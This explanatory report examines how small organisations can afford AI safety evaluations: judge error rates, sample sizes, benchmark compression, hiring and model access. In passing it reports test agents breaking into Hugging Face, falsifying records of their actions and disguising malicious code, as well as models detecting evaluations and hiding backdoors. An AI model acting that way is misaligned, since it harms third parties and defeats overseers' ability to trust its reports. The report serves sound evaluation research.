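Reviewing only the flagged answers does not show how many harmful answers the judge passed. The first judge passed 9,425 answers, of which 20 were harmful, or about one in 470. If the doctor checked 500 of the passed answers at random, which would take 25 hours, there would be a 35% chance of finding no harmful ones. If the doctor found none, the company could be 95% confident only that fewer than about 0.6% of the passed answers were harmful, so there could still be more than 50 harmful answers.

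The company could try to correct for the judge's errors by arithmetic instead:

> true harm rate = (share flagged − false-flag rate) / (catch rate − false-flag rate)

With the figures above, the formula gives (5.75% − 5%) / (80% − 5%) = 1%, the correct harm rate. But if the judge wrongly flagged 4% of safe answers and the company assumed 5%, the formula would give a negative harm rate. When harm is rare, a small mistake about the judge's error rates can throw the estimate off by more than the harm rate itself. To estimate both error rates accurately, the doctor needs to label many safe and harmful answers independently of the judge.

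### Reading what agents did

Agents produce far more text to read than chatbots do. Each of the non-profit's records is about 46,500 words long. At 250 words a minute, one person would need about three hours to read each record and nearly 2,500 hours to read all 800, so the non-profit's budget includes an automated judge.

Evaluators commonly use software to search the records of test runs, then check what it flags themselves. Jaffe and Sherburn had a model look for cheating in every run, and confirmed each case by hand before discarding a result. At METR, software and staff both flag suspicious runs, and several people review them. About 1,000 runs should take a day of machine time, but the whole process usually takes at least one to two weeks, partly because of this review and partly because tasks and equipment break.

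An investigation in August 2026 tested the limits of this delegation. In July, agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks had broken into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI working out what had happened. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, and more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had exchanged. Even if each transcript were only a million tokens long, one person would need about 65,000 hours to read them all.

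The investigators gave most of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. This used about $400,000 of credits. OpenAI provided the credits free and raised the investigators' usage limit tenfold. The analysis agents produced more than a thousand pages but made serious mistakes. One left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and the investigators did not notice for some time. Another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. A search for agents that had falsified the record of their own actions found 96 but missed several.

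The summaries also tended to reflect the viewpoint of the agent under investigation. One agent had disguised a malicious code change with an innocent description, and the analysis did not make clear that this was deceptive. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the investigators, wrote that the outputs were often "missing key details, wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand", as Mother Jones reported. GPT-5.6 Sol also powered about 5% of the agents in the attack. The investigators saw no sign that it had lied to them, but were not confident they would have noticed.

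Checking the work by hand was difficult because a short extract made little sense without the pages around it. Narrower checks worked better. The investigators traced a random sample of 100 messages back to their authors and concluded that their transcripts covered the agents behind well over 95% of the activity on the main message board. METR judged that a competent human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of the errors, but that the job would have been impossible in six days without AI. According to The Decoder, METR acknowledged that a full investigation, including how training had caused the behaviour, could take weeks or months.

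### Which jobs remain

Software cannot replace people in human baselines and novice trials, because these tests measure people. If a model played the beginner, an evaluator would have no way of knowing whether it behaved like one. In the laboratory trial, 40% of the participants with access to AI never uploaded an image to it, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. A simulation might easily have got both results wrong. Small organisations will usually have to use results from larger studies, even though the models tested in them are out of date.

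People also have to set the standard that software applies. If one model writes the health company's messages, another answers them and a third marks the answers, all three may make the same mistake about when chest pain is urgent, and the chatbot will pass. The doctor has to decide what the right advice is, label answers to calibrate the judge and check a sample of the answers it passed. On the assumptions above, deciding the advice, reviewing the first judge's flags and checking 500 passed answers would take about 71 hours, compared with 517 if the doctor read everything.

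The non-profit gains less. If the judge flagged a tenth of its 800 records, reading only those in full would take about 250 hours instead of 2,500, but writing the 100 tasks could still take up to 3,000 hours. A model could draft some of them, but someone would still have to confirm that each task is possible, has no shortcut and tests the intended behaviour. Checking for impossible tasks matters because, in the OpenAI tests, the agents that began looking for ways to cheat had usually been given tasks that nobody had realised were impossible.

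## Can smaller evaluations give the same evidence?

Many benchmarks contain more questions than they need. If every model gets two arithmetic questions either both right or both wrong, asking the second adds nothing. *Are We Testing Too Much?* (Ling, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reviews 119 papers on "benchmark compression", which means estimating a model's result on a whole benchmark from its result on part of it. Running a tenth of the items would cut a small organisation's computing costs to about a tenth. That may be enough to rank models, but showing that a dangerous failure is rare takes far more evidence.

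### Choosing which questions to keep

Many methods borrow from item response theory, a set of statistical models developed for standardised exams. The basic formula gives the chance that a test-taker answers a question correctly:

> P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ (theta) is the model's ability and b is the question's difficulty, measured on the same scale. When the two are equal, the model has a 50% chance of answering correctly. The parameter a is the question's discrimination, or how steeply the chance of a correct answer rises with ability. Analysts estimate a and b from the results of models that have already taken the test.

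Suppose an evaluator wants to tell a weaker model (θ = −0.5) from a stronger one (θ = 0.5).

| Question | a | b | Weaker model succeeds | Stronger model succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Middling difficulty | 2 | 0 | 27% | 73% |
| Very hard | 2 | 3 | 0.1% | 0.7% |
| Poor discrimination | 0.2 | 0 | 47.5% | 52.5% |

Only the middling question separates the two models well. Statisticians measure a question's information as a²P(1 − P), where P is the model's chance of answering correctly and a is how sharply that chance rises with ability. For a model halfway between these two, the middling question scores 1 and each of the others about 0.01, so an evaluator would learn about as much from one middling question as from 100 of either other kind.

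In *tinyBenchmarks*, Polo, Weber and colleagues (2024) applied the theory to MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark of about 14,000 questions in 57 subjects. They collected published results for 395 models and used three-quarters of them to estimate the properties of every question and the rest to check the method. They then sorted the questions into 100 groups that called for similar abilities and kept one from each group. To score a new model, their software combines the model's answers to those 100 questions with predictions for the remaining questions. The estimates were within about 2 percentage points of the full score on average.

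Much of this reduction is possible because MMLU is so large. For a model that scores 70%, a random sample of 100 questions would be wrong by about 3.7 points on average, and a random sample of about 330 would match the 2-point error. The statistical method therefore cuts the test by a further factor of about three. Polo and colleagues also warn that errors could grow if a new model fails easy questions while answering hard ones, or if models improve quickly, and they recommend updating the selection of questions with newer results.

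Perlitz, Bandel and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Benchmarking (of Language Models)*, studied HELM, a collection of benchmarks that could cost more than $10,000 to run on one model. Models kept nearly the same ranks when each benchmark used a tenth as many questions, but leaving out whole benchmarks could easily change the ranking. Their shortened procedure, Flash-HELM, starts with a sample size of 20. If the model is clearly near the bottom, testing stops. Otherwise the sample grows to 50, 200 and 1,000, and a contender for first place takes the full test. On seven new models, this gave almost the same ranks as HELM with up to 200 times less computing.

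The largest savings come from weak models, which drop out early. Someone testing frontier models would save much less, because strong models go through most or all of the stages. Even the full version of HELM could not reliably rank the top two models.

### Why agent tests shrink less

Benchmarks for agents usually have dozens or hundreds of tasks rather than thousands, so fewer can be removed. In *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents*, Ndzomga (2026) tested a rule on eight of these benchmarks that kept only the tasks earlier agents had passed 30% to 70% of the time. On seven benchmarks, this removed 44% to 70% of the tasks. Hugging Face puts the saving at 2 to 3.5 times, compared with 100 to 200 times for tests made of fixed questions. The rule did not work on the eighth benchmark, SciCode, where only four of the 65 tasks were in that range.

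The shorter tests preserved rankings well. Their average correlation with the full rankings was 0.94, where 1 is a perfect match, and the lowest was 0.87. Predicting actual scores was harder. With the best selection method for each benchmark, Ndzomga's predictions explained 90% of the variation in scores when predicting one agent from all the others, but only 65% when the agent used an unfamiliar scaffold.

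More elaborate methods have not clearly solved this problem. *cua-speedrun* (2026) cut OSWorld, a benchmark for agents that operate a computer, to 32 tasks. Its selection method estimated the full score with an average error of 4.4 points, compared with 5.1 for random selection balanced by difficulty and 8.1 for a method inspired by item response theory. The comparison used only nine agents, so the small gap between the best two methods may not hold with more agents. Ling and colleagues also found that random sampling can work about as well as more complex methods, and that no degree of compression is safe for every benchmark.

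Another approach is to choose each question based on earlier answers, as some computerised exams do. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025) applies this to language models. Its method updates an estimate of the model's ability during the test and picks the next question that is expected to be most informative. But as Ling and colleagues point out, the evaluator has to wait for each round of results, and different models answer different questions, which makes them harder to compare.

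Compression therefore works best where testing is already cheap. The health-advice company spends $12 to query its chatbot 1,000 times, so it has little to gain. The agent-testing non-profit would gain more, but it would still have to write all 100 tasks. Because the tasks are new, Ndzomga estimates that five to ten agents must take the full test before the non-profit can choose the medium-difficulty tasks. At $500 for one attempt at every task, those initial runs would cost $2,500 to $5,000. Ndzomga's median saving of 58% would then take about $2,300 off each later $4,000 test, so the non-profit would recover the cost of the initial runs after two or three models.

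A bigger drawback for safety tests is that the rule removes tasks that could reveal rare failures or new capabilities. If agents misuse a password on 5% of attempts, they pass the other 95%, which is above the 70% limit, so the rule would drop the task. It would also drop tasks that no earlier agent could do, although a sudden success on one of them might be the first sign of a dangerous capability. Ndzomga advises against the method when an evaluator needs to make absolute claims about capability, and recommends a full run after any large jump in performance.

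### How many clean results show that a failure is rare?

The safest of five chatbots may still be too dangerous to release. To decide, a developer needs an estimate of how often it fails. If a system fails on a fraction p of attempts, the chance of seeing no failures in n attempts is (1 − p)ⁿ. This chance falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, which gives the rule of three:

> no failures in n independent trials → failure rate below about 3/n, with 95% confidence

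Showing that a system fails less than once in 1,000 attempts therefore takes about 3,000 attempts, all of them clean.

| Clean attempts | Failure rate is below | Chance of missing a 1-in-1,000 failure | Cost at 1 cent each | Cost at $5 each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 90% | $1 | $500 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 37% | $10 | $5,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 5% | $30 | $15,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | Almost 0 | $300 | $150,000 |

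A test of 100 questions may be enough to rank chatbots, but a perfect score on it is compatible with a failure rate of almost 3%. A single failure in 3,000 attempts raises the upper limit on the failure rate from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 630. If an automated judge misses a fifth of harmful answers, the health-advice company would need about 3,750 clean results instead of 3,000.

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applied the same reasoning to published safety benchmarks. A model that gave no harmful answers to the 520 prompts in AdvBench, a widely used benchmark, could still have a failure rate of up to 0.57%. A model that failed once in 1,000 attempts would have a 59% chance of a perfect result. Such benchmarks can still be useful for ruling out more frequent failures. Ruling out a failure rate of 1% takes only 299 prompts, and seven of the eight benchmarks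 in the study have at least that many. Ruling out a rate of one in 100,000 would take about 300,000 prompts.

### When the rule of three breaks down

The rule assumes that the trials are independent. The health-advice company could get 3,000 answers for $36 by sending each of its 200 messages 15 times. But if the chatbot gave much the same answer to a message every time, the company would in effect have only 200 trials, and finding no failures would put the failure rate below 1.5% rather than 0.1%. The non-profit has the same problem with its 800 attempts at 100 tasks. If it found no failures, its upper limit on the failure rate would be between 0.4% and 3%, depending on how similar repeated attempts at the same task are.

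Different prompts can overlap as well, because testers often write families of prompts that are versions of the same request. Kaur suggests a standard approximate correction, which divides the number of prompts by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of prompts in each family and ρ is the correlation between answers within a family. With families of ten and even a mild correlation of 0.1, 3,000 prompts give about as much information as 1,580 independent ones.

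Repeats are still useful for judging a particular prompt. In *The Instability of Safety* (2025), a single answer from the model Llama 3.1 8B matched the majority verdict from 20 answers for 92.5% of prompts, and the majority of three answers matched it for 95%. Testing new situations gives more information about the overall failure rate, but the company's doctor would need 250 hours to label 3,000 different messages at five minutes each, so the total cost would be far more than $30.

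The trials must also represent the situations that matter. Kaur compared two safety benchmarks with 9,089 real messages to chatbots and found that the benchmark prompts resembled each other more than three times as closely as they resembled the real messages. The real messages came from ordinary use, so the benchmarks might still resemble actual attacks. But a low failure rate on either benchmark is not evidence of a low failure rate among the health company's customers. Choosing questions because they separate models well makes a test even less representative, so an evaluator cannot apply the rule of three directly to a compressed benchmark.

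A small evaluation can sometimes give as much evidence as a larger one if it better distinguishes unsafe models from acceptable ones. Kaur imagines a red-teaming campaign that would succeed against 90% of unsafe models but only 10% of acceptable ones. The campaign would be nine times as likely to fail against an acceptable model as against an unsafe one. A fixed benchmark would need about 4,400 prompts without a failure to give equally strong evidence that a model's failure rate was 1 in 2,000 rather than 1 in 1,000.

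This is the most promising way for a small team to get more evidence from fewer trials, but the team has to know how well its attacks work. Kaur recommends testing the attacks on a model already known to have the dangerous capability, which a small evaluator may struggle to find. A campaign of 100 related prompts from one expert counts as one trial, because each prompt depends on the answers to earlier ones.

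### Running cheap tests first

An evaluator can often reject an unsafe system without paying for the whole test. Suppose the non-profit plans 3,000 independent attempts at $5 each and stops at the first failure. An agent that fails 5% of the time would be rejected after about 20 attempts on average, at a cost of about $100. A safe agent would usually need the full $15,000 test. Even an agent that fails once in 10,000 attempts would have a 26% chance of failing during the test and being rejected, although its failure rate is a tenth of the limit.

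The non-profit could spend less by first describing situations to the model, at a cent each, and asking whether it would use a password it had found. A bad answer would be an early warning, but the non-profit would still need to run the full test after a good one, since a model may describe the right behaviour and then act differently when working as an agent.

### Reusing tests and results

Inspect, the AI Security Institute's free testing software, separates a test's cases from its scoring method. A team can therefore run an existing test on a different model, or keep the scoring and write new cases.

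Sharing results could save more, because several groups often pay to run the same benchmark on the same model. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) describes a common format and a public database for evaluation results. Each record can include who ran the test, how they accessed the model, which settings they used and how they calculated the score. Converters can translate results from Inspect and two other widely used testing programs into this format. By May 2026 the database contained more than 200,000 results, covering 22,235 models and 2,273 benchmarks. Hugging Face argues that using each expensive result twice would save more than every compression method combined, but gives no calculation to support this.

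The details in each record matter because tests that look identical can give very different scores. Batzner and colleagues cite LLaMA 65B, which scored 63.7 on MMLU with one testing program and 48.8 with another. The format also allows contributors to include a model's answers to individual questions, but doesn't require it. Without those answers, nobody can check the scoring or use item response theory to design a shorter test. Ndzomga notes that most benchmarks publish only overall scores.

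Reuse has limits when a product has its own instructions, tools or users. Contributors to Drupal, open-source software for building websites, plan to store their results in the Every Eval Ever format and make their tests work with Inspect, but they still need test cases about Drupal. Similarly, the health-advice company could use published scores to choose which model to rent, and Inspect to run its test. It would still need its own messages and its doctor's judgements, and it would have to rerun the test whenever it changed the chatbot's instructions or the provider changed the model.

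The company's own past results would not help much to shorten that run. *Efficient Benchmarking in Production* (2026) notes that compression methods usually learn from the results of many different models, whereas a small developer has a series of versions of one product. The next update may fail a question that seemed redundant because every earlier version answered it correctly. A full run costs $12, so the company has no reason to leave that question out.

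## Who has the skills, and why are they hard to hire?

Even with free software and shared results, an organisation needs knowledge from several fields to decide which harm to test for and to work out what a score means. One person rarely has all of it.

| Field | What a team needs it for | Health-advice company (invented) | Agent-testing non-profit (invented) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine-learning engineering | Running models, building scaffolds, eliciting the best performance | Enough to run its own app | Has it |
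| Experimental design and statistics | Choosing test items, telling a real difference from chance | Lacks it | Has some |
| Security | Attacking a system, keeping an agent sealed off | Lacks it | Can seal off an agent, has little experience of attacks |
| The domain of the harm | Writing realistic cases, judging the answers | Has a doctor | Lacks biology and advanced hacking |
| Users' languages | Testing the product as customers use it | Has English only | Rarely needs others |
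| Law | Privacy, providers' terms, the right to publish | Lacks it | Lacks it |

The company's doctor can recognise dangerous advice, but may not realise that sending 200 messages 15 times each gives weaker evidence than sending 3,000 different ones. If some customers write in Urdu, the company also needs someone who reads it. Contreras notes that a model can follow a safety policy in English and break it in a language with fewer resources. The non-profit's engineers could build the password test themselves, but would need a biologist to test whether a model helps people make biological weapons.

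Large evaluators look for deep expertise in each field. METR wants the engineer who runs its cloud systems, which host many thousands of isolated computing environments at once, to have at least eight years' experience. The AI Security Institute's Misuse Red Team, which attacks the safeguards of frontier models, looks for hands-on research with language models and publications at leading conferences, though it does not expect one applicant to have everything on its list. Its research scientists choose the questions, design the experiments and are responsible for the conclusions, while its research engineers build the software and keep it reliable. At a four-person non-profit, the same people would have to do both jobs.

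Evaluators also need judgement, which is hard to learn from a course. For one senior post, METR wanted someone who could weigh how much an evaluation would reveal against the effort of building and running it, and foresee "where corners can be cut and where they can't". Newer models make this harder. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, said in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* that models are starting to cheat more and to detect when someone is evaluating them. Test designers then have to work out how a model would behave if it did not detect the evaluation.

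AI systems cannot yet do this design work to an expert standard. When METR asked models to devise new evaluations, its staff found none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). METR studies frontier agents, so a model might still be able to design a simpler test of a small company's product. METR published its findings in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which has eleven contributors, almost three times the non-profit's staff.

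### Staff and pay at evaluators

The best-known evidence of a shortage comes from METR, which Business Insider profiled in 2026 under a headline about $500,000 salaries not being enough to fix a talent shortage. The profile put METR's staff at around 35 and its highest advertised salary at $503,000, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?*. Beth Barnes, METR's chief executive, told Business Insider that the problem was talent rather than money. She wants a team many times larger, and governments, companies and even religious groups have asked METR for help, according to a Chinese summary of the profile, 金融界's *年薪50万美元都招不到人，AI安全行业陷入人才短缺困境* (2026).

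METR's own pages support these numbers. It advertised base pay of $285,548 to $503,116 for technical staff, and was open to paying exceptional researchers much more. The headline figure is therefore the top of a range, not a typical salary. In November 2026, METR listed 25 technical and 7 operations staff, plus leadership and policy staff, which fits a total of 35 or slightly more.

Barnes was describing her own difficulties as an employer. Without figures for applicants and refused offers, outsiders cannot tell whether too few qualified people apply or METR sets an unusually high bar.

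The AI Security Institute is much larger, with more than 100 technical staff, and has tested more than 30 models, according to DSIT, the British government department responsible for it. The institute says that most of its red team offers fall between £65,000 and £145,000. The top of that range would match METR's lowest salary only if a pound were worth almost $2. Other public bodies pay less. In June 2026, the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, offered £45,505 to £51,465 for a post in its Offensive Security Unit.

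The AI Security Institute has built a technical staff about four times the size of METR's while paying much less, which suggests that a worldwide lack of candidates does not fully explain METR's difficulty in hiring. The institute recruits at junior as well as senior levels, and it can offer access to several unreleased frontier models, ample computing power and direct influence on government. It also hires mainly in London, while METR strongly prefers people who can work in Berkeley. A small evaluator would struggle to match either METR's pay or what the institute offers.

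Four people on METR's minimum salary would cost the non-profit $1.14 million a year, and staff pay is not falling the way token prices are. Writing its 100 tasks could take up to 3,000 hours, which would cost about $476,000 at the same rate, roughly 100 times its $4,800 computing budget for one model. At the AI Security Institute's lowest salary, the writing would cost about £108,000.

### Safety expertise at small developers

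Contreras claims that most teams developing AI lack dedicated safety expertise, and that engineers often do not have the policy, ethical or specialist knowledge to assess wider risks. He gives no figures. He works for Aymara, which makes a testing tool for developers without such expertise, so he has a commercial interest in the claim. He cites only *The Elephant in the Room* (2024) by Rostcheck and Scheibling. In the abstract, they argue for treating AI alignment as a social science problem and for forming diverse teams, but do not mention a survey of developers.

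The claim is plausible for very small firms, since one full-time safety specialist would be a tenth of the health-advice company's staff. But it is not a measurement, and it does not distinguish between kinds of expertise. The health company has a doctor but nobody who knows statistics or security. A ten-person company selling a security product might have the opposite problem. A survey that recorded only whether firms employ a safety specialist would count both as equally unprepared, although they need different help.

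### Why higher pay has not closed the gap

Evaluators compete for staff with the companies whose models they test. METR promises base salaries "competitive with top AI labs" on its *Careers* page, and has had to raise its offers quickly. In April 2025 it advertised research pay of $158,000 to $276,000. By December, its *(Senior) Research Engineer / Research Scientist* advert offered $250,000 to $450,000, plus a $21,000 bonus for anyone who referred a successful candidate. The jobs may have differed in seniority, so the adverts don't show exactly how fast pay rose.

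Even at these salaries, a non-profit cannot offer shares. That matters more when a developer goes public, as Anthropic recently did, according to Newsroom America. If one evaluator hires someone from another by raising its pay, the number of people able to do the work stays the same.

Training more people is slow because some of the knowledge is hard to acquire outside the largest developers. Barnes worked at OpenAI before founding METR. The AI Security Institute's chief technology officer also came from OpenAI, and its chief scientist and research director had between them led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. Axios reports that some evaluators, including Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, want third parties to test models during training, because a dangerous model could cause harm before its release. Experience at a large developer may soon matter more if they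 do, because they will need to understand how frontier models are trained, which outsiders rarely see.

Security clearance further limits who can be hired for national security work. Recruits to the AI Security Institute's red team must pass a criminal record check and a basic security check before they start, and the institute strongly prefers people who are eligible for a counter-terrorism check. GovInsider's *Building resilience against evolving AI risks within the UK government* reports that the long and restrictive clearance process can stop experts who have not lived in Britain for long from sharing their knowledge in classified settings. It also mentions that rigid promotion rules frustrate staff. Without cleared staff, a small evaluator is unlikely to see the sensitive information used in risk modelling.

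Hiring also takes up existing staff's time. METR's process can include a coding test, take-home work, two kinds of interview and a trial of about two days in the office. If the non-profit gave five candidates a trial like this, one of its four staff would spend two working weeks supervising them.

### Training, certification and borrowed staff

The best-documented way to get more evaluators is to hire less experienced people and train them on the job. The AI Security Institute gives staff five days a year for learning and development, and looks for senior researchers who want to mentor others. METR was mainly hiring people to improve and run its existing evaluations, which takes more software engineering than original research. Both approaches widen the pool of candidates, but they require experienced staff to supervise newcomers. If one of the non-profit's four staff were a trainee, another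 might spend much of the week teaching.

Professional certification could help buyers recognise competent testers. The UK government's 2025 roadmap for third-party AI assurance proposed a skills framework and a code of ethics as groundwork for certification. The framework would show training providers what to teach, but it would not supply experienced teachers. A certificate based on today's tests could soon be out of date. Small organisations might also have to pay more for certified testers while there are too few of them.

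Secondments, in which one organisation lends staff to another, work faster. Some people join the AI Security Institute this way, and Redwood Research contributed a researcher to METR's investigation at OpenAI. The lender loses that person in the meantime, which is serious for a team of four. Staff on loan from a developer may also have a conflict of interest if they test its models.

A small organisation can also divide the work between specialists and its own staff. *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* (Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues, 2025) treats developing an evaluation and conducting it as separate jobs, though it notes that the boundary is sometimes blurred. It suggests that governments could develop tests themselves, work with contractors or give grants to third parties, and recommends public tools and clear guidelines. The health-advice company could then adapt a test that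 specialists had designed and leave the medical judgements to its doctor.

### Can non-specialists interpret the results?

One objection to tools such as Aymara AI is that people without a background in testing may not understand the results. The figures in Contreras's paper show how easily that could happen.

He compared the tool's verdicts with those of one human reviewer on 226 answers, about 35% of which were unsafe. The tool caught 91% of the unsafe answers, and 89% of its flags were correct. At the 1% harm rate assumed earlier for the health-advice company, the same error rates would make only about 13% of the flags correct.

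The rankings are also easy to misread. Average scores for the 20 models ranged from 86.2% for Claude Haiku 3.5 to 52.4% for Command R, yet Contreras found no statistically significant difference between any two models after correcting for the number of comparisons. A buyer could wrongly trust the ranking or wrongly conclude that all 20 models were equally safe. Contreras attributes this result to his small sample. His method also treated the large differences between easy and hard topics as random variation. Because all the models answered the same questions, a paired comparison might have found real differences, but a non-specialist would be unlikely to know that.

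A user can also choose a policy that measures the wrong thing. Contreras's policy on professional advice requires the model to include a disclaimer with any medical advice and to avoid making specific, high-stakes recommendations as if it were a licensed expert. Under that policy, a chatbot might fail for telling someone with chest pain to call an ambulance, but pass for giving vague reassurance with a disclaimer. Contreras also discarded 24 of his 250 questions because the tool had scored the answers inconsistently. In one, someone who has found a lump asks whether to worry and whether the chatbot can diagnose it. The health-advice company would particularly need to test questions like that.

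Non-specialists can still use such tools to find failures. If a tool turned up an answer telling someone with chest pain to rest, the company's doctor would recognise the danger without statistics, and the company could fix it. But the company would need expert help before using a score to choose between models or to claim that its chatbot was safe. At $139 an hour, the rate for the expert red-teamers described earlier, three days of a statistician's time would cost about $3,300. The non-profit needs expert help for every test it publishes, because other people will rely on its scores without seeing the answers behind them.

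## What access to models do outside and small testers get?

Most small evaluators get the same access to a frontier model as any paying customer. Once the model is on sale, they can send prompts and read the answers, with the developer's filters switched on. A few better-known evaluators see unreleased models or training records, on terms each negotiates with the developer. Testers without such access cannot answer some safety questions, however many prompts they can afford.

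### Levels of access

A developer can give an evaluator use of the model, information about it, and time. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) treats these separately because an evaluator may have plenty of one and little of another.

Black-box access lets testers only send inputs and read outputs. They may still see more than a customer would, for example if the developer shows them the model's raw reasoning or gives them a "helpful-only" version that the developer has not trained to refuse. Grey-box access adds a partial view of the model's workings, such as the probability it gave to each token, and often the ability to fine-tune it. White-box access gives testers access to the model's internals, including activations (the signals inside the model as it processes text) and gradients (which show how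 small changes would alter its output).

Charnock and colleagues combine these into three Access Levels, AL1 to AL3, each with at least 20 business days for testing. They wanted to fill a gap in the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which calls for "appropriate" access without defining it. They read AL1 as the minimum under the Code, AL2 as the state of the art and AL3 as going beyond it, but acknowledge that the Code is open to other readings.

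| Access | What the tester gets | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public use | The released model, filters on | Whether a customer can get a particular dangerous answer | What the model could do without its filters |
| AL1 (black-box) | Use before release, raw reasoning, helpful-only version, filters on or off, basic information | Whether the model can help with a dangerous task when it does not refuse | Whether it has hidden behaviour that no prompt triggered |
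| AL2 (grey-box) | Also token probabilities, fine-tuning, filter responses, details of the developer's tests | How likely a rare answer is, and whether more training brings out a hidden ability | What inside the model produced the behaviour |
| AL3 (white-box) | Also full internals, full internal reports, a breakdown of the training data | Signs that the model is hiding an ability or a harmful habit | Whether the tester has read those signs correctly |

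Testers need less access to show that a system can fail than to show that it is safe. If the non-profit's agent uses a password that nobody gave it, a single case is enough to show that it can fail, even if the testers only used the public service. If it never does so in 800 attempts, it may be well behaved, but a filter may have stopped it or it may have recognised the test. Its raw reasoning might show that it recognised the test, and switching off the filters would show whether they had stopped it.

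Token probabilities can greatly reduce the number of queries needed to find rare behaviour. Suppose the non-profit asks a model to choose between A, using the password, and B, asking for permission, and the model would choose A once in 1,000 times. With black-box access, the non-profit would need about 3,000 queries to have a 95% chance of seeing A at least once. With grey-box access, it could read the 0.1% probability from a single query. The reduction is much smaller for a long task, because an agent can reach the same misuse by many routes, each with its own probability. It is also smaller if the model reasons before it answers, because the probability of A then depends on that reasoning.

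Some hidden behaviour is almost impossible to find by sending prompts. A backdoor, for example, is a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. If the trigger could be any three words from a vocabulary of 20,000, a tester would have 8 trillion combinations to try, which would cost $80 billion at one cent per prompt. Charnock and colleagues note that even the full training data would not make up for a lack of white-box access in this case.

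*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper et al., 2024) argues that evaluators should see a model's internals, its training process and other background information. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a report from the British defence and security think tank RUSI, summarises the reasons. Black-box testers can try only a limited number of inputs, and their choice of inputs biases the result. They may also misunderstand why the model gave an answer, because they do not know how its developer designed it.

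The case for white-box access is strong in principle, but most of the evidence comes from open-weight models. In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues knew of no outside evaluator that had tried white-box testing on a closed model. Deeper access also takes more time and skill to use. The health-advice company would gain little from gradients, since it mainly wants to know what its chatbot tells customers and can learn that by asking the chatbot questions.

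### Standards for access and assurance

AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, sets "minimum operating conditions" for outside evaluations. According to Charnock and colleagues, one condition is that evaluators have enough technical access to assess the specific characteristics under evaluation. The standard also recommends that evaluators receive, where relevant, the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model), information about training, existing internal test results and known weaknesses. If customers can fine-tune a model, the Forum recommends that evaluators be able to fine-tune it too.

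Under AEF-1, the access an evaluator needs depends on the claim it wants to make. The non-profit could therefore use black-box access to report that an agent misused a password in 12 of 800 attempts, but it would need much more access to claim that the agent had no hidden tendency to do so.

*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) so that readers know how much confidence to place in an audit. At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and mostly assess particular systems. At the highest level, they can rule out that the company has deceived them about anything important.

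AAL-1 matches the best current practice and is the recommended starting point for all frontier AI. AAL-2 is a near-term goal for the leading developers and requires more non-public information, less reliance on the company's own claims and a broader review of how the whole company manages risk. AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet feasible. Even a perfect white-box test of one model would not meet the higher levels, because a company can also cause harm through poor security, bad decisions or internal use of models it never releases.

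### What a small evaluator can get

Paid use is the easiest access to get, and it is enough for many tests of finished products, including most of what the non-profit wants to do. However, the developer's safeguards can hide how capable the model is, and request limits can keep the sample too small for a clear result. The tests also come too late to influence the decision to release the model.

Research credits make testing cheaper but don't change what access testers get. OpenAI's Researcher Access Program, for example, has offered up to $1,000 of credits, which expire after a year. That would pay for 200 of the non-profit's 800 attempts on one model. OpenAI was far more generous to the investigators of the Hugging Face attack, but they were working inside the company on an incident that had already made the news. A small team cannot plan ongoing tests around credits that the developer may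 not renew.

Open-weight models give a small team full white-box access without anyone's permission. The team can fine-tune them, read their activations and repeat a test years later on exactly the same model. This makes them the best models for developing a method and learning how often it fails. But the team has to pay for computers powerful enough to run them, and a result on an open-weight model is only weak evidence about a closed model with different training and safeguards.

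Access to unreleased models usually goes to established evaluators and tends to be short. Apollo Research, which tests whether models deceive their developers, and the UK's AI Security Institute had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release, according to Charnock and colleagues. Evaluators with three weeks or less usually cannot design new tests, build a scaffold for the model or repeat tests that went wrong.

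METR's June 2026 evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol shows what a well-known evaluator can negotiate. METR (2026) reports that OpenAI provided the final model, a "railfree" version (presumably one without the usual safeguards), the model's raw reasoning, a guide to setting up its agent software and answers to questions about risk. METR used the models through an API, as customers' software does, so its access to the models themselves was closest to AL1. It also signed a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve its report. The four-person non-profit would have less bargaining power than METR.

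### Terms of service and safe harbours

Safety testing can look like misuse. A provider may not be able to tell from the prompts alone whether thousands of requests for harmful advice come from a researcher or a criminal. The many automated queries in a thorough evaluation might also look like distillation, in which a competitor uses a model's answers to train a copy. Hurel and colleagues note that OpenAI accused the Chinese company DeepSeek of this in 2025, and they recommend that developers review query patterns even when they have given an evaluator access.

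If the provider closes the account halfway through a test, the evaluator loses the money already spent and may be unable to repeat the work. This risk gives small teams a reason to use milder attacks, which make the system look safer than it is. The health-advice company risks even more if it attacks its own chatbot through the account that serves its customers, because a suspension could shut down the product.

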